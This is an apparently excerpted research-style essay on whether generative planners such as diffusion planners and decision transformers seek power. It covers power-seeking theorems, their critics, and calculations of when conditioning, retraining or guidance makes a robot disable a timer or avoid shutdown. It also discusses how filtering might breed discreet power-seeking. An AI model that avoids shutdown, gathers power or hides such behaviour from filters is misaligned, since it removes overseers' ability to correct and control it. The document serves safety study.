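A planner can represent exactly what a charger does and still never send a robot to one. The instrumental convergence argument applies only if the planner selects for the requested outcome strongly enough to choose useful means that appear in hardly any of its training recordings. Several theorems describe which kinds of decision-maker tend to choose such means, but they mostly leave out the behaviour prior, so applying them to generative planners takes some extra work.

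### Why most goals favour having options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state s as how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the total reward the best policy for R collects from s onward. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the robot's choices can't affect the reward for the state it is already in, and the factor in front converts the total into roughly an average reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off for good has a power of 1/2. A robot that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages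 2/3.

Turner and colleagues determine what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. For example, suppose a run can end on any of four squares, and the robot needs the charger's extra moves to reach three of them. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the squares, the best square is one of those three, so an optimal robot goes to the charger under three-quarters of the rearranged goals. They prove more generally that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second.

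Similar reasoning applies to shutdown, which is a single state the robot can never leave. If the robot could settle in several other states, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid being switched off, at least for a robot that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited run.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the robot observes fully. They also count every rearrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

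### Choosers that can be redirected

No trained planner is optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. The proof relies instead on *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing the goal can change the choice. Let A be the outcomes available without the charger and B the larger set available with it. Suppose each goal that leads a decision-maker to favour A has n rearrangements that lead it to favour B, and no rearranged goal is counted twice. Then at least n times as many goals lead to B as to A. In the maze with four final squares, n is 3.

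Many ways of choosing meet this condition, including some that people have proposed as safer than maximizing. A satisficer that picks at random among the squares that are good enough will usually need the charger, because most of those squares are beyond it. The theorem also covers any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples include Boltzmann choosers, which pick outcomes in proportion to the exponential of their utility, and even choosers that minimize utility. A chooser that always picks the same option is an exception, because changing its goal can't redirect it.

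However, Turner and Tadepalli assume a uniform base distribution in their proof for quantilizers and best-of-N selection. Their Boltzmann chooser has no prior, whereas Diffuser's formula multiplies the exponential of a plan's return by how common the plan is in the data. With a skewed prior, a plan's chance of selection depends on its prior probability as well as its utility, so swapping the utilities of two plans doesn't swap their chances.

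A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose 98% of the recordings lead to an ordinary ending, and two other endings, which both need the charger, make up 1% each. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. With a uniform prior, the theorem guarantees that at least four of the six favour the charger. With the skewed prior, the chance that the robot goes to the charger is:

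| Method | Ordinary ending worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 0 | Assignments that favour the charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 of 6 |
| Sample from the top tenth | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0 of 6 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 11% | 62% | 2 of 6 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 1 | under 0.1% | 60% | 99.6% | 4 of 6 |
| Keep the best of 100 samples | 0% | 63% | 87% | 4 of 6 |
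| Sample from the top hundredth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4 of 6 |

So a skewed prior does break the symmetry that the theorem needs, but strong enough selection restores the result. Under exponential weighting, a charger ending becomes more likely than the ordinary one when

β · (u_charger − u_ordinary) > log(p_ordinary / p_charger)

where u is an ending's utility and p its share of the recordings. Here the right-hand side is log 98, or about 4.6, so with β = 1 an advantage of 5 is just enough. Sampling from the top tenth can't reach that point, because it multiplies the charger's 2% share by at most ten, however good the charger endings are.

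Retargetability also depends on competence. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN explores too little to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could train it to go elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and therefore more likely to seek power. The decision transformer that ran almost identically whatever return its operator requested is similarly hard to redirect, and that is the only reason the theorem doesn't apply to it.

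A diffusion planner that fixes the desired end state in its plan is much easier to redirect, as Eq-Net's 83.3% success rate with new start and goal pairs suggests. If most of a building lies behind one locked door, such a planner must get the door open to reach most destinations. In that mild sense, a good route planner already meets the theorem's condition. Whether it could also plan to fetch the key depends on what it has learned from its recordings.

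### What the critics dispute

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many goals, but trying takes a lot of time and may well fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too.

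Thorstad also doubts that counting rearranged goals is good evidence about any actual agent. Someone who prefers helping an old woman across the street to robbing her would rob her if those two values were swapped, but that doesn't make it likely that they could have ended up with the swapped values. The count is also easy to manipulate. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave and where it counts sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. An intelligent agent would probably see little difference between Dreamland and being off, in which case the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do.

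Gallow argues that rationality alone would bias a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such bias toward survival or acquiring resources. Generative planners may lack even the bias toward leaving less to chance. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, a planner asked for a return of 1 chooses a gamble with a 10% chance of returning 1 over an option that always returns 0.9.

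*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney compares options by the probability distributions over final outcomes that they let an agent bring about. If one option allows everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

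Many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first option, and an agent that likes only one outcome should take the second. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which today's planners don't have.

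Gallow and Tarsney consider agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent values extra options by the best use it could make of them, and Turner and colleagues define power in terms of that best use too. A planner conditioned on success instead weighs options by how well the recorded robot used them. Suppose the robot used two doors equally often. The left door leads to success half the time. The right door leads to ten rooms, one of which guarantees success while the others guarantee failure, and the robot picked a room at random. The right door gives more power, because a robot that knows which room guarantees success can always choose it. But only 10% of the recorded runs through that door succeeded, so a planner conditioned on success takes it one time in six.

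Retraining makes the planner more likely to take the right door, which gives it extra options, because its new training data contains runs that use those options well. When asked for success, the planner always enters the correct room after going through that door, so all its runs through the door succeed. After three rounds of retraining on its successful runs, it takes the right door about 62% of the time.

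### Two routes to success

Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged goals matters less for generative planners, because an operator knows what outcome they requested and often knows what the recordings contain. Carlsmith suggests in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that one might be able to restate instrumental convergence so that it relies less on agency and more on how a given kind of training generalizes. For generative planners, one can start by calculating how conditioning changes the probability of a rare but useful route.

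Suppose a robot has to reach an exit before a timer ends its run. In 1% of the recordings, the robot first switches off the timer, and 99% of those runs succeed. In the other 99%, it goes straight for the exit and succeeds half the time. A maximizer always switches off the timer. For a perfectly trained planner asked for success, the probability is

P(timer | success) = 0.01 · 0.99 / (0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.50) ≈ 2%

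The request roughly doubles the share of runs in which the robot switches off the timer, but the robot still almost always goes straight for the exit. It succeeds in about 51% of runs, although it could succeed in 99%. On this task, the planner barely selects means for their usefulness.

Now suppose the exit is much harder to reach, so that the direct route succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Among the rare successful recordings, most now show the robot switching off the timer, so the planner does this 91% of the time. The network and the method are the same, and the timer route is just as rare in the data as before. The table shows how often the planner switches off the timer for different combinations:

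| Share of recordings that switch off the timer | Direct route succeeds 50% of the time | 5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Conditioning can multiply a route's probability by at most 1 divided by the overall success rate in the recordings. When the direct route succeeds half the time, that limit is about 2. When the direct route succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the overall success rate is about 1.1%, and the limit is about 92. An operator can calculate this limit without knowing that the timer route exists. If a request matches only one recorded run in 10,000, an unwanted route could become up to 10,000 times as common.

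Operators often request returns that are rare in the training data, such as expert-level returns or returns near or above the best recorded. Rerunning a planner until it does something useful also conditions on success. A planner that behaves normally on easy requests may therefore behave quite differently on hard ones.

The other limit is what the recordings cover. If no recording shows a robot switching off the timer, a planner that matches its recordings exactly will never do so, whatever the operator requests. But stitching, whether by the network or before training as in Lee and Choi's work, can produce routes that no recorded robot took. So the important question is how often the trained network, given no request, would generate a route in which the robot switches off the timer, and the original recordings may not be enough to determine this.

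### More rounds and stronger guidance

Retraining on successes makes the timer route more common even when the direct route works fairly well. If the success rates stay at 99% and 50%, each round multiplies the odds of the timer route by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. After k rounds, counting the first request as round one, the odds are

(1/99) · 1.98^k

The robot switches off the timer in 23% of runs after five rounds, 38% after six, 55% after seven and 90% after ten. As Douglas and colleagues' retraining theorem predicts, this increase happens without anyone asking for a better result or changing the method along the way.

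The assumption of fixed success rates matters because retraining should also make the robot better at the direct route. If the direct route succeeded 90% of the time from the start, it would take 49 rounds of retraining for the timer route's share to pass half. If both routes succeeded equally often, the timer route's share would never grow. So designers can weaken the pressure toward an unwanted means by making the ordinary one work better.

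Before retraining, designers could also remove runs in which the robot switches off the timer. In the first case, removing just over half of the successful runs of this kind each round would stop the route from spreading. When the direct route succeeds only 0.1% of the time, they would need to remove about 99.9%. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that giving negative feedback for power-seeking could inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly. Here the equivalent would be stopping the timer in a way the filter missed. Those runs would stay in the training data and spread as before.

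Strong classifier-free guidance has a similar effect in a single round. In the ideal case, a guidance setting of ω raises each route's chance of success to the power ω, so ω replaces k in the formula. With the original success rates, the setting of 1.6 used in *Muninn*'s experiments would make the robot switch off the timer in about 3% of runs. The setting of 5 that Grislain and colleagues used would give 23%, the same as five rounds of retraining. Real guided sampling only approximates this distribution, so the true figures could differ a lot.

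If a program samples 100 plans, correctly predicts each one's chance of success with a separate score, and picks the highest-scoring plan, it will choose a timer plan 63% of the time, compared with 2% for ordinary conditioning. The selection method that performed best in Lu and colleagues' maze experiments is therefore also more likely to pick rare means, provided that its score reflects their value.

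### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether diffusion planners or decision transformers gather resources, or avoid being switched off, as a means to a requested outcome. A small, little-noticed test may exist, but the numbers for the timer remain predictions about ideal planners.

The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' key-and-door test, in which the decision transformer learned from random behaviour to pick up the key, a useful means. This fits the calculation, because a robot can't succeed without the key, so every successful recording includes picking it up. But picking up the key was hardly unusual by the standard of the timer example. The result also doesn't show whether the robot would leave the key behind if the door were already open.

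Language models provide slightly more evidence, though only by comparison. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 study in which language models fine-tuned to maximize the reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the expectation that training on reward makes models more likely to pursue useful means such as power, but it is weak evidence about a planner that has only learned to reproduce recordings.

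In the 2026 grid-world study, the language model sometimes fetched a key that no longer had any use. A generative planner that sends a robot to a charger might be acting from a similar habit. One test would be to disconnect the charger, let the planner observe that it no longer works, and see whether the planner still sends the robot there.
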